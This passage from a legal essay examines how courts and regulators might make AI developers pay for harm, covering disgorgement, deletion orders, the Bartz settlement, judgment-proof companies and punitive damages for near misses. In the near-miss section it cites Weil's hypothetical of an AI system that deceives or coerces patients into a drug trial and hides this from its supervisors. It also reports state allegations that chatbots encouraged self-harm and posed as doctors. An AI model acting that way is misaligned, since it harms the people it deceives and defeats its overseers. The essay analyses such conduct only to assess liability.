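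On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a person can be a victim without being poorer if the defendant interfered with a legally protected right, as the coal and cave cases show. When a wrongdoer has gained and nobody has lost, a court can put both sides back where they were only by taking the gain. Courts of equity prefer that to letting the wrongdoer keep the money.

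This reasoning would help people whose data a developer took without permission, since they seldom lose a measurable sum. But the ruling concerns only the SEC, which enforces securities law. The SEC might use disgorgement against a developer that sold shares while misleading investors about how well it controlled its models. The proceeds would go to the investors, not to a company that the models had attacked.

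The Court did not decide whether Congress's amendment after *Liu* allows the government to keep disgorged profits instead of giving them to victims. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that defendants should in future have a right to a jury. Since 2021 the SEC has obtained orders for nearly $25 billion in disgorgement and interest, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Clears Path for SEC's Disgorgement Authority*, but an order does not guarantee that the defendant will pay.

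### Getting the money to victims

The SEC can send money to investors through Fair Funds. Penalties used to go to the Treasury even when investors had lost heavily. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let the agency put penalties into a fund for victims, along with any disgorged profits. An administrator finds the investors, checks their claims and divides the money according to a plan that the SEC or a court has approved. In 2019 the agency collected $1.5 billion in disgorgement and penalties and paid $1.2 billion to investors, according to Hamodia.

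WorldCom, a telephone company that hid billions of dollars of costs, produced one of the largest of these funds. In 2003 a federal judge approved a penalty of $2.25 billion. Because WorldCom was bankrupt, it satisfied the penalty with $500 million in cash and $250 million in shares of the reorganised company. The judge said shareholders had lost perhaps as much as $200 billion. If they lost that much, the fund could repay them less than half a cent for each dollar lost.

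The Mandatory Victims Restitution Act of 1996 requires US federal judges to order restitution for property crimes and fraud, including when the defendant is a company. Judges must order the full amount of the victims' losses, whatever the defendant can afford. They may decline if there are too many victims for restitution to be practicable, or if working out who caused which loss would delay sentencing too much.

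The Japanese manufacturer Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 after giving carmakers false test data about airbag inflators that could explode. The judge ordered $975 million in restitution, with $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for people the airbags had injured or their families. Carmakers were to receive the larger share, even though the defect had killed people, because the crime was lying to the carmakers.

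Criminal restitution would do less for the victim of an AI agent. It requires a conviction, and so usually proof of intent. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the 1996 act does not cover what a victim spends on its own private investigation. A company in Hugging Face's position might have to pay for its investigation, one of its main costs, even if a prosecutor won.

### Orders to delete a model

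The FTC has also made companies give up what they built with people's data. According to the FTC, the photo-storage app Everalbum turned on face recognition by default for most users and used millions of faces from their pictures to develop a system that the company sold to businesses. The FTC also said the company kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum paid no money but had to delete those photographs and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

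In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a diet app that had collected data from children under 13 without proper consent from their parents. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to destroy the children's data and any models or algorithms derived from it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said the system had wrongly matched thousands of customers. Employees followed some of them around its shops, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any models made from them, and tell outside companies to do the same.

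Lawyers often call this "algorithmic disgorgement", but the remedy destroys the product instead of transferring the profit to anyone. The FTC therefore doesn't have to work out what the model was worth, which is the question that makes restitution difficult. After *AMG*, deletion is also easier for the agency to seek than money. But all three companies agreed to their orders, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced deletion on a company that resisted, as a frontier developer would if its model had cost billions of dollars.

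### The *Bartz* settlement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paid far more than any of these companies over data it should not have had. Three authors sued it in August 2024. In 2025 a federal judge held that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which copyright law permits. But the judge also held that Anthropic would have to face trial for downloading books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The parties settled before trial.

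*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued in July by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, approved a payment of $1.5 billion plus interest, covering 482,460 works. Authors and publishers share the payment for each work, which is about $3,000 before costs. By April, rights holders had filed claims for 91% of the works. The lawyers requested $187.5 million in fees, but the judge called that a windfall and awarded $101.6 million.

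Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. The first payments to authors went out in November 2026. They were about $2,200 a work, or some 70% of the total, according to the novelist Courtney Milan, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026).

The company must also destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries and any copies, except where the law requires it to preserve them, but it keeps its models. One author asked the judge to order the models' deletion, and another wanted Anthropic to stop training on scanned books. The judge replied that such requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had told the court that none of its commercially released language models had the pirated collections in their training data. The authors gave up claims about past copying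 of the listed books, but they can still sue over the models' output and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment settled claims for damages and was not disgorgement. The Copyright Act lets owners of registered works choose statutory damages instead of proving their losses or the infringer's profits. A court can award $750 to $30,000 for each work, as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing, and as much as $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The parties defined the class so that every work qualified for statutory damages. Anthropic therefore faced damages of between about $362 million, at the ordinary minimum, and $72 billion, at the maximum for wilful infringement. The parties could compromise on $1.5 billion without calculating what Anthropic had gained.

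If the authors had sought Anthropic's profits, they might have recovered very little. If Anthropic's statement about its training data is correct, it would be hard to trace any revenue to the pirated files. Buying a copy of each listed book at $20 would have cost less than $10 million, so an award of only the saved purchase price would have been under 1% of the settlement. An author's loss on a single unsold copy is smaller still. Statutory damages allowed a much larger recovery than either loss or gain could have supported, though only for people whose books met the registration rules.

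Some authors objected that $3,000 was too little when the law allows up to $150,000. The judge answered that they might have lost at trial, and that courts have doubted whether the Constitution permits very large statutory awards to a whole class. Both are good reasons for an author to settle, but they also mean that the top of the statutory range will deter a developer much less than it appears to.

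### A company with no profit to take

The *Liu* limit is especially awkward for AI developers, which can become extremely valuable before they make any profit. In its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the rise in the company's value increased the value of what it owed them, which added to its loss.

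The charge is a poor guide to whether the business makes money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. The operating loss was only $693 million, and on the company's own adjusted figures it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion. In any case, a court would not rely only on the company's overall profit or loss, because disgorgement covers the profit from a particular violation.

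But the parties can still dispute how to calculate that profit. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and brings in $2 billion in its first year after running costs. If the court deducts the whole cost of training from that year's income, there is no profit to surrender. If it spreads the cost evenly over three years, the first year's profit is $1 billion. *Liu* lets judges refuse some deductions when an entire business is wrongful, but most of what a frontier developer does is lawful.

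A rise in valuation is even harder to recover, because most of it belongs to shareholders. The company itself gains when it sells new shares. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion in its public offering at $83 a share, according to Infobae. The shares opened at $111.50 and then fell below the offer price. To make the company surrender some of that money, a court would have to decide how much of the share price was due to one act of wrongdoing, which is difficult when the price is so volatile. Employees and early investors would keep their gains unless they took part in the wrongdoing, and recovering executives' pay requires separate rules.

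One alternative is to take what the company saved by neglecting safety. The Environmental Protection Agency does something similar with polluters. Since the 1980s it has used a computer model to estimate how much a factory gained by delaying or avoiding pollution controls, and it seeks at least that much as part of the penalty. A company that put off a $4 million filter for a year would owe about the return it could have earned on the money, or $320,000 at 8%.

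This works best when a rule specifies what the company should have bought. Pollution permits do this, but few rules specify how many weeks an AI developer must spend testing a model. The saving can also be much smaller than the total gain. In the earlier example of a precaution that delays a release, a company that skipped it gained $12 million: $4 million in savings and $8 million in profit it would otherwise have lost to a rival. Recovering only the $4 million would leave the company with two-thirds of that gain. Still, an agency that could demand the saving whenever it found a missing precaution, without waiting for an accident, would close much of the gap in the table.

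A share of revenue is easier to calculate than profit, and a developer can't reduce it by buying more chips. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or €15 million if that is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would be about $138 million. That amount depends on the company's size and may bear no relation to what it gained or whom it hurt. Under *Liu*, an American court could not order such a payment as equitable disgorgement. Congress would have to create it as a penalty, and after the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) a defendant could probably insist on a jury.

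Where a developer has taken data, a court could charge it a reasonable licence fee, as American courts do for patent infringement. There is some evidence of market prices, such as the publisher HarperCollins's 2024 offer to authors of half of a $5,000 fee for a three-year licence to train an AI model on a book. A licence fee doesn't depend on the developer's profits, so it suits a company that is losing money. However, a developer that expects to pay the market price if it is caught, and nothing otherwise, has no reason to ask first, so the fee has to be well above that price to deter. A licence fee also wouldn't work for a break-in, because there is no market in licences to steal credentials and so no price to base the fee on.

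Deletion is a stronger threat than any of these payments because losing the model would hurt a developer whether or not it had made a profit. But the punishment could be far out of proportion to the wrong, for example if a court destroyed a model that cost $3 billion to train because 0.1% of its training data came from an unlawful source. A developer facing that penalty might fight every claim to the end, and a judge might look for reasons to find no violation. An order to retrain without the disputed data is more proportionate, provided the data's owner also receives money.

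### Copies and descendants

Deletion worked reasonably well for companies like Everalbum because they held their models themselves, but it is much less useful once other people have copies. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A court could have ordered Meta to erase its own copy, but other people would still have had theirs. Developers who choose to publish a model's weights lose the ability to recall it on the day of release.

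Developers can also transfer much of what one model learned to another without copying its weights. In March 2023 Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a small version of LLaMA, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Alpaca answered many simple requests about as well as the OpenAI model, and the project cost less than $600. If a court had then ordered OpenAI to delete its model, Alpaca would have been unaffected. Developers routinely train new models on text generated by older ones, so a single unlawful dataset may contribute to several generations of models.

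An order could cover these descendants by requiring the company to delete every model it had trained on the first model's output. The FTC's orders already extend to models that a company derived from the data, but nobody has tested whether that includes a model trained only on another model's answers. The company also trains each generation on other data, so the case for destroying later models weakens. After two or three generations, an order wide enough to cover every descendant might require a developer to destroy nearly everything it sells.

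Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" particular material without retraining them, but the models can still retain much of it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports tests of several unlearning methods. With some methods, the models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and this rose to 83% after compression, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run. A judge who accepted unlearning in place of deletion would need an expert to test the model after every change.

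Lawsuits are also slow. *Bartz* took almost two years from the first complaint to final approval, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period. Deleting the old model would then do the developer little harm, and its engineers would still know how they had built it. A temporary injunction early in the case would be more effective, because it could stop the developer from selling the model or using it to train others while the court decided. The developer would have to keep a sealed copy as evidence.

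## Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A court can order a company to pay damages or surrender its profits, but claimants can recover only what the company is able to pay. Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Megan Garcia and four other families, then filed for bankruptcy that October. Frontier developers have far more money than Character did, but they could also do far more harm.

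### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court may award. Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* explains how this affects safety. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. More safety work would halve that chance.

| | Without the safety work | With it | Saving |
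|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $5bn | $2.5bn | $2.5bn |
| Expected bill for the developer under strict liability | $0.5bn | $0.25bn | $0.25bn |

The developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so it will spend at most $0.25 billion on work that is worth $2.5 billion to society. If the work costs $1 billion, the developer skips it, and society is $1.5 billion worse off on average.

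The developer also has little financial reason to make a disaster smaller. A shutdown system that cut the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion would spare the victims $400 billion, but the developer would lose everything either way. Because it would have to pay in full for a $10 billion accident, it may spend its safety budget on preventing ordinary accidents and neglect catastrophes.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence. Under strict liability, a developer that does the safety work still has a 0.5% chance of losing all its assets. Under negligence, a developer that does the safety work a court would have required is not liable, which saves it an expected $0.5 billion (1% of $50 billion). For $1 billion of safety work to pay for itself, a developer would need $200 billion in assets under strict liability but only $100 billion under negligence.

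For very large harms, this weakens the case for strict liability. But under negligence, a developer will do the safety work only if it expects a court to find later that the work was necessary, which is far from certain. Neither rule stops the developer from releasing the model when it should not. If the release would earn $1 billion, the developer goes ahead under strict liability even without the safety work, because it expects to pay only $0.5 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

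### Limited liability, subsidiaries and bankruptcy

Judgment-proof companies exist partly because of limited liability. Shareholders can lose the money they invested, but the company's creditors can't normally take the shareholders' houses or savings. A parent company is a shareholder too, so if it puts a dangerous plant in a subsidiary, it usually risks only what the subsidiary owns. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" and make the parent pay, but mostly when the parent has abused the arrangement, for example by emptying the subsidiary's bank account.

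In 2006, the American energy company Kerr-McGee spun off its chemicals business as a separate company called Tronox, leaving it with decades of pollution debts. Kerr-McGee kept the oil and gas fields, and another oil company, Anadarko, bought it that year for about $18 billion. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. A judge ruled in 2013 that the spin-off had been a fraudulent transfer, meaning one that wrongly put assets out of creditors' reach. Anadarko agreed to pay $5.15 billion in 2014, after five years of litigation.

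Bankruptcy law decides who gets what is left. Lenders who hold collateral come first, followed by the lawyers and bankers running the case and a few favoured groups. Injured people usually share the remainder with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. Suppose a company has $60 million, all of it pledged as collateral to a bank. It owes the bank $50 million, injured people $150 million and suppliers $50 million. The bank takes its $50 million, which leaves $10 million. Even if the case itself costs nothing, the injured people get $7.5 million of that, or five cents for each dollar they are owed.

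### Superfund and the parent company

Superfund, the American law on toxic waste sites, deals with companies that can't pay by making more people liable. Congress passed it in 1980, after buried chemicals had leaked into homes at Love Canal in New York State. The government can recover cleanup costs from a site's present owner, whoever owned it when the waste was dumped, the companies that sent the waste, and some of the hauliers. It doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the law covers waste dumped before 1980. If the harm can't be divided up, liability is joint and several, so the solvent companies also pay the bankrupt ones' shares.

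By the mid-2010s, companies had committed more than $30 billion to cleaning up Superfund sites or repaying the government for doing so. A company that might have to pay for an entire cleanup has a reason to check which contractor takes its waste today, though charging it for waste it dumped in 1965 can't change what it did then.

Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay a subsidiary's Superfund costs. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary. The government must either pierce the corporate veil or show that the parent itself ran the polluting plant. The ruling gave new protection to parents in parts of the country where appeals courts had made it easier to hold them liable, and changed little elsewhere.

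Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference to test the theory in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. They compared subsidiaries' plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection. The plants there invested less in controlling pollution but did not produce more. Sussman (2019), discussing the study at a conference, put the fall in one kind of pollution-control activity at 15% to 17%. Akey and Appel report that the increase in emissions came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts.

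This is good evidence that limited liability affects safety, though the emissions were mostly routine pollution rather than disasters. *Bestfoods* may also have encouraged parents to stay out of their subsidiaries' environmental decisions, because a parent that runs the plant itself can still be liable. The study can't easily separate this effect from that of having less to lose.

Many states have their own versions of Superfund, and not all of them impose strict liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared unintended releases of pollution under the different state laws. The 1999 version used state totals from 1987 to 1995. Strict liability made spills less frequent and less severe overall. But smaller firms were associated with more spills in the strict-liability states, perhaps because they had taken over the riskier processes, though state totals can't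 show that any particular firm did so.

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in a 1990 article that companies' efforts to avoid liability for long-term hazards increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A later study by Alberini and Austin did not find that the number of small firms had necessarily grown. The findings conflict on whether liability creates small firms, but both suggest that some dangerous work goes to companies with few assets to lose.

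### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days. BP had net assets of about $102 billion, so it could pay amounts that few companies can.

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for an offshore spill pays the whole cost of removing the oil, but the act capped other damages, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. The cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. BP gave up the cap within weeks of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill and agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. A federal judge found BP grossly negligent in 2014, so the cap would not have protected it.

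After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4 billion, then settled most of the federal and state governments' claims for $20.8 billion. By 2018 the company estimated that the spill had cost it about $65 billion in total. It sold $38 billion of assets to raise money and is paying the governments from its earnings over many years. Congress debated a much higher cap on operators' liability for spill damages but didn't pass one. Regulators have raised the cap only for inflation, to about $168 million in 2023, so a later spill by a small operator could leave many losses uncompensated even if the operator had the money.

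It is harder to show that paying $65 billion made BP safer. In its annual reports, BP counted 74 leaks and similar accidents in the most serious category in 2011 and 20 in 2015. But these are the company's own figures, it had sold two large refineries in the meantime, and the government had tightened the rules on offshore drilling. BP had also paid more than $1 billion in compensation after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, but this didn't prevent the disaster five years later.

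Superfund lets the government seek payment from many parties, but this leads to long disputes over who owes what. Under the Oil Pollution Act, it is usually obvious which company must pay for a spill, but how much victims recover depends on the liability cap and that company's wealth. An AI disaster could raise both problems, since several companies may have contributed to the system and only one or two of them may be rich.

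### What Character's bankruptcy leaves for claimants

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under a court's supervision. Character Technologies estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

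CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company blamed its bankruptcy on the price of computing power and AI talent as well as legal expenses, and that it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The settlements with the five families were still preliminary at the time. Anything Character had not paid them by 12 October is now a claim in the bankruptcy, probably an unsecured one.

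The filing automatically halted private lawsuits against Character, but it did not stop states from trying to change how the company behaves. Kentucky alleges that the chatbots encouraged self-harm, and Pennsylvania alleges that they posed as doctors. According to National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*, a state may still be able to win an injunction against unlawful conduct, but it can't collect a money judgment from the company's assets during the bankruptcy case.

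Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, won the app and the business at an auction on 1 December. Character valued the winning bid at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and $24.7 million of that is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney is to pay $20 million, mainly for a permanent licence to some of the technology. The two bids come to about $52 million, roughly a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation, and less than $45 million of that is cash. The judge still had to approve the sales at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

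Character wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of old claims, so injured users would have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds rather than from the buyer. Courts have allowed this even for employment discrimination claims. A buyer is still liable for what it does after the sale. In theory, such a sale helps claimants because buyers pay more for assets without lawsuits attached. According to National Law Review, Character's banker approached 28 possible buyers before the bankruptcy, and they said the company's legal troubles were a serious obstacle to a deal.

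Character had already lost much of what made it valuable. In 2024 Google rehired Character's founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). Disney then hired 66 of the 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times what it offered for the licence, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. None of that money will go to claimants, though it may be fair pay for future work. Forty-one states objected that the hiring discouraged other bidders. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

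Google, Character's co-defendant, can pay the families, and Character's bankruptcy does not automatically protect it. However, the January agreement was only "in principle", as Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). A family whose child used a chatbot from a company with no rich partner would have to rely on what remained after the sale.

### What frontier developers could pay

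The leading AI developers could almost certainly pay for harm at the thresholds lawmakers have used to define an AI catastrophe. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used $500 million of damage as one of its tests. California's SB 53 uses $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13.7 million when it weighs safety rules, which puts 50 deaths at about $685 million, though courts calculate damages differently. The judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay the damages it owes, starts well above these thresholds for the leading developers but well below them for a company like Character.

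Valuations overstate how much developers could pay in damages. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares at a $500 billion valuation, but OpenAI received none of the money. Anthropic's public offering did raise about $93.5 billion, but a developer may spend that much on computing long before anyone sues. Alphabet, Google's parent, had a stock-market value of more than $2 trillion at the end of 2024, but its net assets were $325 billion, and it had $96 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly.

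A company can turn its valuation into cash by selling new shares, but after a disaster its share price would collapse just when it needed the money. BP lost about half its market value in the weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but it still had oil fields that others wanted to buy and customers who kept buying petrol. An AI developer's main assets might be a model that nobody dares to run, staff who can leave, and chips that lose value each year, if it owns its chips rather than renting them.

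Alphabet could probably pay for another oil spill as costly as Deepwater Horizon, and Anthropic might be able to soon after a funding round. Neither could pay for a $500 billion harm from net assets at those levels. At the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million per death, a million deaths would amount to $13.7 trillion, and no company could pay more than a small fraction of that.

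### Making more assets reachable

Congress could reverse *Bestfoods* and make parent companies pay for harm their subsidiaries cause. Akey and Appel's results suggest that this would improve safety, especially where the subsidiary is financially weak. The change would matter most if a technology company put its riskiest AI work into a thinly funded subsidiary. It would not help if OpenAI or Anthropic ran short of money, and companies could avoid it by becoming partners instead of owners. Neither Google nor Disney became Character's parent when it licensed the technology and hired the people. A rule modelled on Superfund could make such partners jointly liable, but if it covered every licensee, it would also discourage careful companies from taking over useful technology from failing ones.

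A minimum-assets rule would let a company train or release a dangerous model only if it could pay for a certain amount of harm. American offshore operators already have to show that they can pay between $35 million and $150 million, but BP's spill cost more than 400 times the upper figure. A minimum high enough to cover the largest harms can exclude companies that would do more good than harm, a problem Shavell analysed in 2005. A minimum of $500 billion would exclude every AI developer. The company must also keep the money available, and setting aside $50 billion that could have earned 8% a year costs it $4 billion annually. Legislators therefore usually let companies buy insurance instead.

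Bankruptcy law could also require companies to pay injured people before lenders. In the example of the company with $60 million, the injured people would receive the whole amount, or 40 cents on the dollar instead of five. The bank chose to lend and could charge for the risk, whereas the injured people never agreed to take it. Lenders would also have a reason to ask about safety before they lent, because they might lose their money after an accident. The Supreme Court of Canada took a step in this direction in 2019, when it ruled that the estate of Redwater, a bankrupt oil company, had to meet its duties to clean up old wells before it paid its lender.

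Lenders would try to get around such a rule, for instance by owning the chips and leasing them to the developer. Priority also doesn't increase the assets a company has. A developer with $50 billion in assets still can't lose more than that, so in Shavell's model its incentive to take care stays the same unless its lenders demand more care. The reform would most help victims of smaller companies with large loans.

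The most radical proposal comes from *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, a 1991 article by Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman. If a company could not pay for all the harm it had done, its shareholders would pay the rest in proportion to their holdings. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in assets had a stock-market value of $900 billion before it caused the $500 billion disaster. Its shareholders would owe the remaining $450 billion, so someone whose shares had been worth $10,000 before the disaster would owe $5,000.

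Shareholders and the company together would then bear the full cost of the expected harm, so spending $1 billion on safety work that prevented $2.5 billion of expected harm would raise the share price. Nobody would owe more than a proportionate part of the damages, so investors wouldn't need to know how rich the other shareholders were, and shares could still trade easily. Hansmann and Kraakman also wanted liability to fall on whoever held the shares when managers first realised that large claims were likely or when the claims arrived, whichever came first, so that shareholders couldn't escape it by selling as soon as they heard the news.

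California had a similar rule until 1931, which made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings. Mark Weinstein found in 2003 that share prices hardly reacted when it ended. That suggests the rule was not ruinous for investors, but also that they may not have expected to pay often. Until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Richard Grossman found in 2001 that banks in states with this "double liability" generally took less risk, except in periods of widespread financial distress.

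Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that the shares would end up with people whom American courts can't reach, such as foreign investors with no property in the country, because they would pay more for the shares than anyone who expected to have to pay damages. Collecting from millions of small shareholders would also be expensive, although a court could concentrate on the large funds. If an AI developer has a few very wealthy backers, collecting from them would be easier than collecting from the shareholders of most public companies, and those backers have enough influence to insist on more safety work.

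Shareholder liability is the only one of these reforms that could cover a $500 billion bill in full, and it is probably also the hardest to enact. Even the combined wealth of a developer's shareholders would not cover the damages for a million deaths. A court could make a developer pay for that risk only before the disaster, which is why Weil wants punitive damages for near misses.

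## Punitive damages for near misses

A dangerous AI system may well hurt a few people before it hurts a great many. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making the developer pay for the larger risk when the smaller harm occurs, while it still has the money. The victims would get ordinary compensation, plus punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

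Weil's example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. Some patients fall ill and sue. The system harmed people to reach its goal, but the goal happened to be finishing one trial. Whoever released it couldn't have been sure the failure would be this mild, and Weil thinks they should pay damages for the risk of a worse one.

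The punitive damages would cover only uninsurable risk, meaning harm so large that no court could collect the award. After human extinction, for example, nobody would be left to sue. In his interview with Filan, Weil said insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, although his paper sets the threshold for uninsurable risk at $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and let a company raise it by showing that it could buy more insurance.

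### The formula

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which is about 730,000 deaths at the Department of Transportation's figure. The expected cost is $100 million. The release also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a near miss that does $50 million of damage to a single company. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that this company should receive:

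S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | The uninsurable harm that a reasonable person, knowing what the developer knew or should have known, would have expected from the release | $100m |
| CP | This claimant's compensation | $50m |
| CT | All the compensable harm to expect from the release | $500,000 (1% of $50m) |
| EP | How far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk | 1 |
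| EA | The average of that figure across all the compensable harms | 1 |

The claimant's $50 million is 100 times CT, so the award is 100 times N, or $10 billion. The developer has a 1-in-100 chance of paying it, so its expected payment is $100 million, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe. The factor of 100 is again the 1/p multiplier, where p is the chance of a near miss.

Punitive damages make a precaution that halves the chance of the catastrophe worth taking. Without them, the precaution would save a developer with $50 billion in assets only about $250,000, because the developer can't lose more than it has. With them, the precaution cuts N to $50 million and the award to $5 billion, so the expected saving is $50 million. A precaution that only makes near misses rarer saves far less. If it cuts their chance to 1 in 200, the award doubles to $20 billion, so the expected punitive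 payment stays at $100 million.

EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how much one quantity changes when another does. If halving the claimant's expected injury would also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If it would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose half of a model's expected compensable harm comes from breaking into computers, with an elasticity of 1, and half from bad medical advice, with an elasticity of 0.2. A dollar of damage from a break-in then brings five times as much in punitive damages as a dollar of damage from bad advice, so the developer has more reason to work on the failures that resemble a catastrophe.

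Weil defines CT as expected harm, but when he explains how a court would estimate it, he uses the harm the system has actually done. In the example, that harm is $50 million, which reduces the award to $100 million and the developer's expected payment to $1 million. His clinical trial example has the same problem. One hundred patients lose $100,000 each, and the system had a 0.2% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would award the patients $2 billion in total, or $20 million each. That makes the developer pay for the full expected harm only if a near miss was certain. If the chance of a near miss was 1 in 100, the award would have to be $200 billion.

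Rare near misses can therefore require awards larger than the developer can pay. If the near miss in the main example had a chance of 1 in 1,000, the award would be $100 billion, twice the developer's assets.

### What the Constitution allows

An award of $10 billion on top of $50 million in compensation is a ratio of 200 to 1, the same as in Weil's clinical trial. The US Constitution forbids states from taking property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court has read this as a limit on punitive damages.

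In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), BMW had repainted a damaged car and sold it as new. The US Supreme Court told judges to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the punitive damages compared with the harm, and what penalties the law set for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim against a driver, who then faced a judgment of more than three times his cover. The Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and that the limit may be an equal amount when the compensation is substantial.

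In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a suit by a smoker's widow, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit.

| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio | What the Supreme Court did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMW v. Gore* | $4,000 | $2m | 500 to 1 | Rejected the award as grossly excessive |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* | $1m | $145m | 145 to 1 | Rejected the award; Utah's highest court then set it at about $9m |
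| *Philip Morris v. Williams* | $821,000 | $79.5m | 97 to 1 | Sent the case back without ruling on the amount; Oregon's highest court upheld the award on other grounds |
| The near miss in the example | $50m | $10bn | 200 to 1 | |

The company in the example could receive $450 million in punitive damages, nine times its compensatory damages. The developer would expect to pay $4.5 million, less than a twentieth of the risk it had created. If punitive damages only equalled compensatory damages, it would expect to pay $500,000.

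*Philip Morris* may be a bigger obstacle than the ratio, because nearly all the harm in N would fall on people outside the lawsuit. A jury may consider danger to the public when judging how blameworthy the conduct was, but it may not increase the award to punish the defendant for harm to those people. Weil notes that some precedents support high ratios. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions if it had worked. That case looks much like a near miss, but the Court said in *Philip Morris* that the potential harm in such cases meant harm to the claimant, which excludes almost everyone an AI catastrophe would kill.

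### Malice, recklessness and who could change the rule

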